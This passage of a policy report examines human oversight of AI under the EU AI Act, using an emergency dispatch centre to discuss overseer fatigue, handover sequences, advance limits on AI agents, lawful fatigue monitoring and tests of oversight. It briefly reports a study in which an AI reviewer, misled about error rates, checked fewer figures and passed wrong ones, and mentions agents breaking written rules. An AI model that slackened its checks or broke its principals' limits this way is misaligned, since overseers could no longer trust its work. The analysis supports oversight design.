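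A limit on alerts per person is therefore easier to justify than a limit on hours. The centre can calculate when people will run out of time, but no experiment described so far gives a number of hours after which oversight fails. The provider should test people on its own system late in a shift and at night, and then state the longest watch, the number of alerts per hour and the number of overseers that its results support. It should set the length of a watch separately from the length of a shift, because attention can fade long before the shift ends. For example, the dispatcher might oversee the ranking for an hour and then answer calls for an hour.

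The screen also affects how much work each alert takes. The EDPS advises against giving overseers excessive information, and warns that even a colour can encourage them to accept an output too hastily. A useful alert would show the dispatcher the caller's symptoms, his waiting time and why the software's output is uncertain, all in one place. But a screen that is too calm and simple could leave her with too little to engage with.

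Faas and colleagues found that workshop participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with other overseers. They connect these wishes to a model of good work in which jobs are stimulating, build mastery, give people some control, involve contact with others and make tolerable demands. The workshops support treating boredom and isolation as design problems, but they did not test whether overseers caught more errors with the resulting designs, so they don't show that a particular screen will solve those problems.

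### How a car checks that its driver can take over

The most developed technical precedent is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer a car and control its speed at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. European Union law makes the regulation compulsory. The time limits below come from the version that took effect in January 2023.

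Unlike Uber's test car, a car with such a system must handle every situation, including emergencies, by itself while the system is on. The driver must take over when the car signals that they must. The system switches on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available.

After that, the car must keep detecting at least two separate signs that the driver is available, each within the last 30 seconds. Blinking, a conscious head movement and use of a control that only the driver operates can count. If the car cannot detect two signs, it must give a warning immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must demand that the driver take over. It must also demand a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

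When the car issues this demand, it must cut off any film or other distraction on its own screens and make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. Meanwhile it keeps driving and may slow down, but it is not normally allowed to stop. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel, the car hands over control only once it confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road.

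If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs what the regulation calls a minimum-risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, unless a severe failure requires it sooner. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It may not move off again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

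If a driver faints at 130 km/h, the car could travel for 55 seconds, or almost 2 kilometres, before it begins to stop. The last signs of availability may take 30 seconds to expire, and the warning can add 15 seconds and the demand at least 10. Braking at 4 m/s² would then take another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. A manufacturer may design the car to react sooner.

Such a delay is tolerable only because the car keeps steering and avoiding obstacles. A provider can't rely on the dispatch software in the same way, because the dispatcher is there to catch errors the software doesn't recognise. The provider should therefore copy the order of the steps but not the time limits. The dispatcher is closer to a driver under a separate United Nations regulation, No. 171, which covers assistance systems that do only part of the driving and leave the driver responsible.

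The check also shows very little about the driver's judgement, since a drunk person can blink and turn their head. Those movements may show that someone could respond to a loud alarm, but not that the dispatcher could still recognise a heart attack from jaw pain and nausea. Detecting more than responsiveness is technically harder and raises its own legal questions.

### A control sequence for the dispatch centre

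The following sequence adapts those steps to the dispatch centre. It is a proposal, and the time limits are only examples.

1. Normal operation. A named dispatcher oversees the ranking, and a second fit person has agreed to take over if necessary.
2. Doubt about readiness. The dispatcher says she is struggling, a supervisor becomes concerned, she reaches a limit on hours or alerts, or she leaves an alert unanswered for a minute. The software prompts her again and notifies the second person.
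3. Reduced autonomy. Until someone resolves the doubt, the software stops ranking calls it is unsure about and sends them to another desk, where a person ranks them.
4. Transfer. The second person reads the open calls, asks what the dispatcher has already decided and confirms that she has taken over. The dispatcher stays until then if she can.
5. Safe state. If nobody confirms within three minutes, the system diverts the calls to a neighbouring centre.
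6. Resumption. A fit person restarts normal operation after reviewing the calls that the software ranked while the overseer's readiness was in doubt, and after dealing with the cause.

The trigger in step 2 is only a reason to check, because a dispatcher may leave an alert unanswered while she helps a caller perform resuscitation. The EDPS suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as short questions about a scenario or simulated anomalies, which re-engage overseers and help measure their attention. They suit a dispatch centre only in quiet moments, since a question during a rush takes time away from callers. A check that raised one false warning in every 50 hours of work would interrupt about one ten-hour shift in five, and staff would probably start dismissing it.

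Reducing the software's autonomy can easily make things worse. Requiring the dispatcher to approve every action, which is the obvious method, would give more decisions to the person whose judgement is in doubt. The decisions have to go to someone else, or the system has to do less. A car can reduce the demands on everyone by slowing down, but the dispatch centre can't control how quickly people fall ill.

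A transfer works only if the second person has time to learn the situation. Gaube and colleagues require sufficient situation awareness for a safe handover. Someone resting in the next room may need several minutes to wake up and read the list, and those minutes count towards the time condition. If the centre cannot wait that long, the second person has to be following the queue already. A colleague who has worked the same ten hours may be no fitter than the dispatcher, so the centre should stagger the shifts.

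The second person can also check individual rankings without taking over completely. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, from parallel review, in which both judge the case without seeing each other's answer. Parallel review prevents a tired dispatcher's opinion from influencing her colleague. It also doubles the checking time, from 120 minutes an hour to 240, which would take up all of four overseers' time. A centre might reasonably reserve it for calls where a mistake could be fatal.

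The system should need more than an answer from the original dispatcher before it resumes, because an alarm can rouse someone for a minute without making her fit to continue. Requiring the second person's agreement would prevent her from dismissing the alarm on her own. The AI Act does not expressly require that agreement or a safe state that the system enters by itself. But Article 9 puts design measures ahead of warnings, so a provider that could feasibly build an automatic fallback would need a good reason to offer only a stop button.

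### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, so the United Nations regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. It may change lanes to reach the hard shoulder if it is capable of doing so, and otherwise it stops in its own lane. A safe state is therefore the least dangerous option available, and the provider has to work out in advance what that will be.

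For the dispatch centre, switching the software off could be worse than leaving it on. In the earlier example, the software misplaced 20 of 1,000 calls and a rested dispatcher missed 4 of those errors. Suppose the centre also has a fixed protocol that ranks callers from a short list of questions and misplaces 30 calls in 1,000. With nobody available to check, switching to the protocol would leave 30 calls misplaced, compared with 20 if the software ran unchecked. Diverting the calls to a rested dispatcher at a neighbouring centre would leave only 4, as long as she had time for them.

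But the figure of 20 assumes that the software is working normally. If it is behaving strangely, nobody knows how many calls it will misplace, while the protocol will still misplace about 30. The right fallback therefore depends on whether only the overseer is in doubt or the software is too. A centre that lets the software continue alone should do so for a limited time, record when that period began and not claim that anyone oversaw the rankings during it.

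Some tasks cannot be stopped or delayed. A surgical robot may be holding a blood vessel closed, and letting go would kill the patient. If the patient would bleed to death in two minutes and a relief surgeon needs ten to arrive, a surgeon on call does not meet the time condition, so the second fit person must already be in the room. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible and leave open what should happen then. The most defensible answer is that the provider must either make the risk acceptable without relying on the overseer or not sell the system for that use.

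### Breaks, rotation and friction for AI agents

Often an AI agent's only overseer is its user, with no supervisor watching for fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. Switching to work without AI has the broadest potential benefit because it interrupts monotonous checking and keeps the person in practice. The paper includes no experiment testing whether these measures improve oversight of agents.

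Enforced breaks help only if the agent also pauses or someone else takes over. If a programming agent keeps working while its overseer has lunch, she will return to dozens of changes that she has to catch up on. Pausing does little harm in most programming work, so a programming agent has a simpler safe state than dispatch software does. But stopping halfway through moving a customer database could leave the records unusable, so the agent should finish the step or restore the previous version before it pauses.

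Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to add "strategic friction", which makes people think before they approve. An overseer might have to record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question about what her approval assumes. For consequential actions, the system could require explicit verification or offer several options instead of a single recommendation.

Friction works well for an overseer who could think carefully but isn't doing so, and less well for one who is too tired to, because it requires effort she cannot make. It also takes time. Adding 30 seconds to each of the dispatch centre's 60 hourly checks would add 30 minutes of work an hour and keep three overseers busy 83% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company that wants people to adopt its agent has a reason to leave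 friction out.

They partly address the extra effort by proposing fewer, better-chosen approvals. The agent could act freely within stated bounds, and a person could review completed work as a whole instead of approving every command. This seems sensible because the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely rejected a dangerous command after many harmless ones. But reviewing completed work comes too late for irreversible actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, so these still need approval beforehand.

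Breaks and rotation still help when an overseer's judgement is degraded because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they work whatever her judgement is like at the time. An organisation should therefore put scheduling first and use friction for a few serious decisions. The schedule should not depend on the overseer noticing that she needs a rest.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

A person can also do some of the oversight before the agent starts, while she is fit. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that watching an agent's every step would defeat the purpose of using one, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards is too coarse to prevent some harms. They propose that a person set out a "normative agenda" in advance, containing the rules, constraints and values the agent must respect and the conditions under which it must come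 back to her.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It sorts dozens of messages an hour, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests. Before it starts, she might tell it never to discuss unpublished results and to refer every journalist to her. The agent then works within those limits. Afterwards she reviews its actions and the reasons it recorded for them, and improves the instructions for the next round.

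Written limits let an overseer who may become tired do the hardest thinking while rested. They also replace the understanding that a human assistant would pick up at work. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't. Baum and colleagues point out that talking to an AI agent may not change how it will behave, so overseers have to make their reasons explicit in a form that the agent can follow and they can later check.

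Written rules can fail in specification, translation, compliance or inspection. A research leader might forget to specify that a collaborator's plans are confidential, or her AI agent's settings might not capture what she meant. The agent might break a rule it received correctly, or she might skim the records afterwards and miss the breach. Fatigue can still cause trouble if she writes the rules or reads the records while exhausted, but she can usually choose a better time for both. Where possible, a technical barrier is safer than a written rule, since an agent with no access to unpublished results cannot reveal them.

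Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as an addition to real-time oversight. A person still has to respond when the agent meets a condition for referring a matter back. The matters referred will often be the most difficult ones, and they may arrive when she is least able to judge them. The instructions should therefore also state what the agent does if no fit person answers. The email agent can leave the journalist's message until morning, but an agent with no such harmless option needs a second person on duty.

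They also argue that the person who sets the limits must answer morally for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Being exhausted when the harm occurred would not remove that responsibility. In an organisation, this is a reason to look first at whoever set the limits and the roster, who may not be the employee on duty at the time.

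They consider their approach arguably in line with Article 14. For a high-risk system, limits set beforehand would probably not be enough alone, because the article requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. Such limits could still protect against some predictable lapses. The dispatch centre's doctors could decide, on an ordinary weekday, that the software may never rank a caller with jaw pain and nausea lower than third. The man would then have been third even if the exhausted dispatcher had overlooked him. But somebody would have had to think of that combination of symptoms in advance, and if five callers had matched the rule on the same night, the software could not have put them all in the top three.

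## May an overseer's condition be monitored, and how well does monitoring work?

A dispatch centre can relieve an unfit dispatcher in time only if it knows she is unfit. EU law generally lets employers use AI to detect fatigue, but it bans most AI that infers emotions at work, and the ban probably covers boredom. Accuracy is a harder problem than legality. The EU requires new cars to warn drowsy drivers, yet a car can meet the minimum standard while missing more than half of the drowsy episodes in its tests.

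### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, whereas Article 14 does not yet apply. Workers are poorly placed to refuse such monitoring. The legislators also doubted that it works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

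The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or way of typing. The ban therefore does not cover software that infers a mood from the wording of a text. The guidelines are not binding, and some of their readings are open to challenge. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban mentions only emotions, whereas the Commission extends it to intentions.

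Fatigue also falls outside the ban. Recital 18 of the Act classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Under the guidelines, identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition either. Using a camera to detect drowsiness from the dispatcher's eyelids should therefore be lawful under Article 5. Detecting drunkenness is probably lawful too, since drunkenness is a physical state, although recital 18 does not mention it.

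Disengagement and overload are harder cases. The European Commission treats measuring employees' boredom and generally monitoring their stress levels as prohibited in most workplaces. It says that a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, but may track where their eyes point during an online exam. By analogy, the dispatch centre could check whether the dispatcher is looking at the list but not whether she finds it tedious, though the same camera could supply the data for both. Counting the calls in her queue would be a safer way to detect overload than measuring her stress.

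The safety exception might still allow the centre to go further. Under the guidelines, an employer may measure stress or lack of concentration if it poses "a specific danger", as it could for someone working with dangerous machines or chemicals. Safety here means protecting life and health, not property. A dispatch centre has a good argument that a lapse of concentration could kill a caller, although the Commission's examples concern more immediate physical dangers. A recruitment firm can't argue this, because wrongly rejecting candidates harms their rights but not their health. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect both, but the exception only covers dangers to life and health.

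When the exception applies, the monitoring must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers. The employer must ask whether a less intrusive method would work, and may not reuse the data to judge work performance. Detecting burnout or depression remains prohibited even if the employer calls it a health measure.

The dispatch centre could also monitor its staff by accident. According to the guidelines, the ban does not cover software that analyses the voices on emergency calls, but such software may pick up the dispatcher's voice as well as the caller's. Under the guidelines, systems that may capture staff in this way should have safeguards against screening them, and the deployer is responsible for ensuring that staff are not harmed as a result. The centre should therefore not search the same recordings for signs that its dispatcher is frustrated.

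### When the monitoring tool is itself high-risk

An emotion recognition system that qualifies for the safety exception is still high-risk. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an overview by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, places the detection of purely physical states such as fatigue outside the high-risk biometrics category. But fatigue detection could be high-risk as an employment tool, because point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, or to allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour or personal traits.

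The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that the Commission interprets the employment category broadly in its draft guidelines. Even so, a device that warns only the dispatcher and stores nothing hardly evaluates her performance. If it reports her to a supervisor, scores her over several weeks or takes her off the desk, it looks much more like a tool covered by point 4(b). No court has ruled on when point 4(b) covers such a device.

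As a result, software that tracks how quickly an overseer responds to alerts is more likely to be high-risk than a camera that watches her eyelids, even though the software intrudes less on her body. This is because the software measures her performance, while the camera measures a physical state. The software's provider probably couldn't use the exemption for low-risk systems because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out, that exemption is unavailable to systems that profile people, for instance by scoring their behaviour or reliability.

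If the tool is high-risk, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. These requirements probably don't apply to a simple reaction-time test with a fixed pass mark, because it is unlikely to count as an AI system.

### Health data and platform work

The GDPR applies whether or not the tool is high-risk. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, and a record of tiredness may well be health data. One bad night reveals little, but months of readings could indicate a sleep disorder, depression or a pregnancy. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A cautious employer would therefore treat fatigue scores as health data.

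The European Commission notes that the GDPR's definition of biometric data requires that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification, while the AI Act's definition does not. A camera that measures a person's eyelids without identifying the person may therefore use biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. Whether the readings are health data is a separate question.

The employer also needs a legal ground. According to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, emotion recognition introduced at work also requires consent under data protection law. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that employees can rarely consent freely, because they may lose their job if they refuse. For fatigue detection, an obligation under employment law or the rules on occupational medicine may be a firmer basis. A sensible arrangement, drawn from occupational medicine, would let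 a health professional bound by confidentiality see the readings and tell the manager only whether the dispatcher can work tonight.

The AI Act lets countries keep or introduce stricter rules to protect workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. According to the Commission's guidelines, EU employment law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives before introducing such technology.

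The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which countries must apply from December 2026, is more restrictive. It covers people who get work through a digital labour platform, such as freelancers who check an AI system's outputs through an app. Platforms may not use automated monitoring to process data on these people's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their state of health. Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no safety exception. It is unsettled whether ordinary tiredness is a "state of health" or a "psychological state", so a platform that scored its reviewers' fatigue would take a considerable legal risk. The dispatcher works for a public service and falls outside these rules.

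### What the methods measure

Monitoring methods measure things that tend to change when people are tired or overloaded. These measurements are often only weakly related to how well someone oversees an AI, and no sensor directly measures whether the dispatcher would notice a misplaced call.

Most published accuracy figures therefore concern something other than how many errors an overseer misses. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which combined physiological measurements estimated mental workload with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, using body-worn sensors and eye trackers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the rules for drowsiness warnings in cars, lets manufacturers use eyelid closure or brain signals as a reference measure of drowsiness. But manufacturers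 must supply their own evidence that the measure is valid and accurate, because the regulation gives no figure for either.

| Method | What it measures | Evidence of accuracy | Weakness for overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reaction-time test | Slow or missed responses to a simple signal | Lapses increase with lost sleep, but this gives no detection rate for poor oversight | Interrupts the work and does not test judgement |
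| Eyelid closure | How much of the time the eyes are shut | Accepted for car tests if the manufacturer proves it valid | Someone can stare at a list without taking it in |
| Brain signals (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Accepted for car tests on the same condition | Intrusive and awkward to wear through a shift |
| Self-report | How sleepy someone feels | Ratings levelled off while performance kept falling | Easy to misjudge or misstate |
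| Work data | Speed and pattern of responses | Tired people slowed down in one experiment and sped up in another | Says little about someone who rarely has to act |

Work data are hard to interpret. Software that treated slow responses as a sign of fatigue would have flagged the tired students in Berlin, who were checking more carefully than usual, and missed the tired sonar searchers, who had sped up. Such software would need to learn each person's normal pattern, which means collecting more data about them.

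Even a perfect drowsiness detector could mislead. It would have correctly identified the sonar searchers as drowsy, but replacing them would have helped little because they were still finding their targets. None of these methods would detect lost skill or excessive trust in the software, because a rested dispatcher with quick reactions can have both problems.

For alcohol, a breath test is a more direct measure than any of these. It shows how much someone has drunk but not how well they can judge a ranking. Whether an employer may demand one depends on national law.

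### The EU's standard for drowsy drivers

Delegated Regulation 2021/1341, which applies to vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h, is useful because it sets a minimum detection rate. The monitoring system must watch for signs such as fewer small steering corrections, more large and fast ones, or growing variation in the vehicle's position in its lane. It must work without biometric information, including facial recognition, and may continuously record only the data it needs to function.

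Drowsiness is defined on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn the driver at level 8, which means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may do so at level 7. To test the system, the manufacturer has at least 10 people drive until they become drowsy, rating their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it is 7 or higher.

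The manufacturer then calculates each participant's sensitivity, which is the same as the hit rate:

sensitivity = correct warnings ÷ (correct warnings + missed episodes)

The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or above 35% in tests on open roads. A manufacturer can instead show that the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. The European Commission prefers this option because it is meant to ensure that the system works for nearly all drivers. The Commission says it set the requirements at a realistic level because the technology was relatively immature and drowsiness affects people differently.

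The acceptance test sets no limit on false alarms. A device that sounded constantly would have perfect sensitivity, although it would breach a separate, general duty to minimise errors. A monitor with a low detection rate may be acceptable in a car, where a warning barely inconveniences the driver and the alternative is no warning, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that a dispatch centre knows its overseers are fit.

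The test also relies on drivers' own ratings of their sleepiness, which is a questionable measure. If a driver is badly impaired but doesn't feel sleepy, the test records no episode for the system to detect, so a system can pass while missing the people who misjudge their own condition. The regulation partly accounts for unreliable ratings by requiring the manufacturer to exclude any test run in which a driver's rating goes from 6 to 8 and back to 6 without a warning.

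Steering also gives the car's software continuous behaviour to analyse, but a dispatcher on the loop may rightly do nothing for twenty minutes, which would leave similar software with no data.

### Using the workplace as a sensor

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating an overseer's workload from her surroundings rather than from measurements of her body. Their example is a submarine technician who monitors the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices, alongside other duties. Many of the alerts are harmless or impossible to fix at sea, so the technician learns to ignore them.

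The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of vessels it is tracking. The proposed software would use these records to estimate the crew's workload. For instance, more than 15 tracked vessels or three manoeuvres within an hour would count as high load. A torpedo in the water would always count as high load.

The software would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to a cyberattack, mainly from whether its communications are active. It would hold back low-value alerts when the crew is busy and pass on more of them when exposure is high. Depending on the result, it could handle an alert itself, ask the technician to check a single step, request a full review or, if communications allow, send the case to experts on shore.

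Holding back alerts is risky because it could hide the one that matters. Conklin and colleagues therefore want the software to keep every alert it handles on its own for later audit, and to send the technician a regular sample for review. They also leave out some signals that an attacker might influence, such as how quickly the display changes, because the attacker might otherwise make the technician look overloaded so that the software would show fewer alerts.

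They did not test the proposal. They call the claim that such data can predict a decline in human review "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and say the thresholds need calibrating against recorded data and people's actual performance.

A dispatch centre could similarly estimate load from the number of waiting calls, the amount of radio traffic and the number of crews already out. This would work for overload, because overload comes from the work. But because the estimate covers the whole room, it could not reveal that one person had slept only three hours or been drinking. It would also show low load on a quiet night, when monotony and the body clock might leave the dispatcher at her least attentive.

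Data about the room can also be personal. When only one dispatcher is on duty, a record of how the room coped shows how she coped. Monitoring the room avoids electrodes and eye trackers, but the centre might still be processing personal data under the GDPR.

### How many alarms would be right?

A detector's usefulness depends on how often overseers are degraded. Suppose a centre checks its dispatchers 1,000 times and they are degraded 50 of those times. The detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity, the share of fit people it correctly passes, of 90%.

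It catches 40 of the 50 degraded dispatchers and misses 10. It also raises the alarm for 10% of the 950 fit ones, which is 95 false alarms. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are right:

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The table varies these assumptions. "Two tests" means that the centre acts only if a second, equally accurate test also raises the alarm. This case assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

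| Hypothetical case, per 1,000 checks | Degraded | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| Sensitivity of 40%, about the car minimum | 50 | 20 | 95 | 30 | 17% |
| Checks only when degradation is common | 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| Two tests | 50 | 32 | about 10 | 18 | 77% |

Checking only at the worst hours makes each alarm more likely to be correct, even with the same detector. A second test also removes most false alarms, but it nearly doubles missed cases. Two drowsiness tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

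An alarm that is right 30% of the time can still be useful if it only prompts a colleague to check on the overseer, but it would be a poor reason to dock someone's pay. When the detector in the original example stays silent, the chance that the dispatcher is degraded falls from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865). That result depends on the detector accurately recognising degraded oversight, and the evidence for the methods above mostly concerns sleepiness, simple reactions or workload.

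### Surveillance, discrimination and concealment

The case for monitoring is strongest where one lapse can kill someone and the person cannot reliably judge her own condition, as in emergency dispatching. The case is weaker for sorting job applications, because the recruiter can usually stop and return to the work the next day, and filming her face would be disproportionate.

Monitoring can also make an overseer's condition worse. The European Commission warns that continuous monitoring with wearable devices may increase stress at work. A dispatcher worried about how her blinking looks on camera has less attention left for the calls.

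Monitoring errors may affect some people more than others. An eyelid camera could misread someone with a drooping eyelid, and a reaction-time test could penalise someone whose medication slows her hands but not her judgement. Suppose two dispatchers are each fit for 200 shifts a year and take one test per shift. If the test's specificity is 90% for one and 80% for the other, the first gets about 20 false alarms and the second about 40. A manager who counted alarms would wrongly conclude that the second dispatcher was less reliable. Comparing each person with her own baseline may help, but it requires more personal data, and the baseline may be wrong if she was already short of sleep when the centre recorded it.

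Conklin and colleagues also say their own proposal must not systematically disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs. Testing average accuracy would not reveal such a disadvantage, so the provider would need to measure false alarms and misses separately for the groups most likely to get unusual readings.

People will also try to beat a test if failing it can cost them money. A dispatcher who loses pay whenever she fails might drink coffee before the test, deliberately respond slowly when the centre records her baseline, or avoid telling anyone that she is struggling. The centre would then lose honest self-reports, which are imperfect but cheap to collect and can include things a detector cannot pick up, such as a newborn at home. The centre can reduce this incentive by paying her for the full shift when she stands down and by keeping the readings out of appraisals and discipline.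 Repeated drinking at work still needs a response, but the centre can handle that separately from routine fatigue checks.

### Who oversees the monitor?

If the fatigue detector is itself high-risk, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee it. The supervisor overseeing it at four in the morning may be as tired as the dispatcher. Giving the supervisor a detector too would add another system to oversee, and the same problem would recur at each level.

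The centre can stop this regress by using the detector in a way that doesn't require close supervision at night. If an alarm only calls a second dispatcher to the desk, a false alarm takes up some of her time, and a missed case leaves the centre no worse off than it would be without the detector. A rested analyst can review the detector by day, comparing its alarms with what the second dispatcher found and checking whether it flags some people unusually often.

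This works only if the centre keeps its other safeguards. If it cancels the relief dispatcher because it expects the detector to catch any problem, every missed case becomes more dangerous. The detector must also make it obvious when it has broken down. The car regulation requires a constant visual warning when the drowsiness system has failed. That warning would reveal a broken sensor, but not a working sensor that misjudges a particular driver.

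The regress would return if the software automatically imposed serious consequences. If it sent dispatchers home without pay, for example, that might count as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the centre would need someone capable of reviewing it properly.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Fixed shift limits, rotation and caps on the queue require no information about an overseer's body or mood. The employer already keeps a roster, which contains ordinary personal data but reveals much less about overseers than a record of their eyelid movements.

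To compare such limits with the hypothetical detector, suppose 200 of the 1,000 checks fall in the last two hours of night shifts, and 30 of the 50 degraded dispatchers are working then. If the centre relieved everyone for those two hours, it would catch 30 cases, compared with the detector's 40, and relieve 170 fit people, compared with 95. The rule takes more staff time and catches fewer cases, but dispatchers cannot cheat it, it singles nobody out, and it does not depend on an accuracy figure that may not hold in practice.

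*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotation and training in recognising signs of fatigue. The training may be more useful for noticing a colleague's fatigue than one's own. A colleague at the next desk can also notice slurred speech, which shift limits would not detect.

These measures also affect whether more intrusive monitoring is lawful. Under the safety exception for emotion recognition, the employer has to consider less intrusive means, and the GDPR's principle of data minimisation supports the same approach to fatigue detection. A centre that leaves one dispatcher alone for ten hours would struggle to justify pointing a camera at her face if it hasn't tried a shorter watch or a second person.

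## How can a claim of effective oversight be tested?

An inspector can quickly confirm that the ranking software has a working override. An experiment can test whether dispatchers recognise a call that needs one, but only evidence from real shifts can show whether they do so at four in the morning. A provider can support its claim about the design with a working override and a good experiment. The centre's claim about its staff, and any claim that somebody oversaw a particular ranking, also need evidence from the night shift.

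### What a checklist can establish

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. Their position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reports no tests of its own.

A checklist turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into items for an auditor to tick, such as whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether she has been made aware that people tend to trust AI too much. The auditor can check the button by pressing it. A training certificate is weaker evidence, because it shows that the overseer attended a course but not that she understood it or remembers it three years later.

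Checklists take little effort, and they catch failures that can be found without an experiment, such as a missing override. Filling in a form can also expose organisational problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

More detailed checklists soon include questions that auditors cannot answer from paperwork. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases, which an auditor can find out from the software. It also asks how the frequency of monitoring ensures timely and accurate detection of anomalies, which nobody can answer without measuring detection. Similarly, an auditor can easily check that nobody oversees the ranking for more than six hours, but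 somebody first has to find out whether six hours is the right limit.

### What needs an experiment

Langer and colleagues describe experiments in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups different explanations of the same output.

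Such experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. But without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it did as the best possible option. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias might eventually help.

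Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This saves money, but it could miss degraded overseers, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The exhausted dispatcher has her certificate, her authority and a working override, so she would pass every item. The severity of a possible error is a better reason to run an experiment than an unclear checklist result.

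*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how the display of an AI agent's steps affects the way people check them. With the existing, wordy display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command hidden among harmless requests also used planted errors.

Other tests use AI reviewers in place of people. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI system check another AI system's business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This result is a reason to run the same test on people, who might react less sharply.

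Evidence from real workplaces is thinner. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, finds that independent evaluations of oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly reports that most research is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

### A test for the dispatch centre

The centre could replay old emergency calls, with names removed, through the real software and screen. Doctors would first agree where each call belongs, and the testers would then move some calls to the wrong place.

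*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI systems, but its method is also useful for testing human overseers. It plants four types of error in scientific papers at three levels of severity, spreads them over several copies so that no copy contains many, and includes a clean copy to count false alarms. In the dispatch centre, a cardiac arrest at the bottom of the list would be a blatant error, and the man with the aching jaw in ninth place would be a subtle one. The testers should report results for blatant and subtle errors separately, because dispatchers could miss every subtle error and still get a good overall score.

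Each dispatcher would do one session rested and another during the last two hours of a night shift, using different calls. Half would do the night session first, so that practice did not favour either condition. All the dispatchers would know that the list might contain errors but not how many. The testers would also run the same calls with nobody intervening, to compare the AI system's performance with and without oversight. This comparison is one of the measures proposed at the seminar that Langer and colleagues summarise in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

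The testers would count detections and false interventions, and time each correction from the moment the error appeared. A correction that comes too late to help the patient counts as a failure. The table continues the earlier example of 1,000 calls, with invented figures for the late corrections.

| Hypothetical condition | Errors corrected in time, of 20 | Corrected too late | Missed | Needless changes, of 980 |
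|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Rested dispatcher | 15 | 1 | 4 | 49 |
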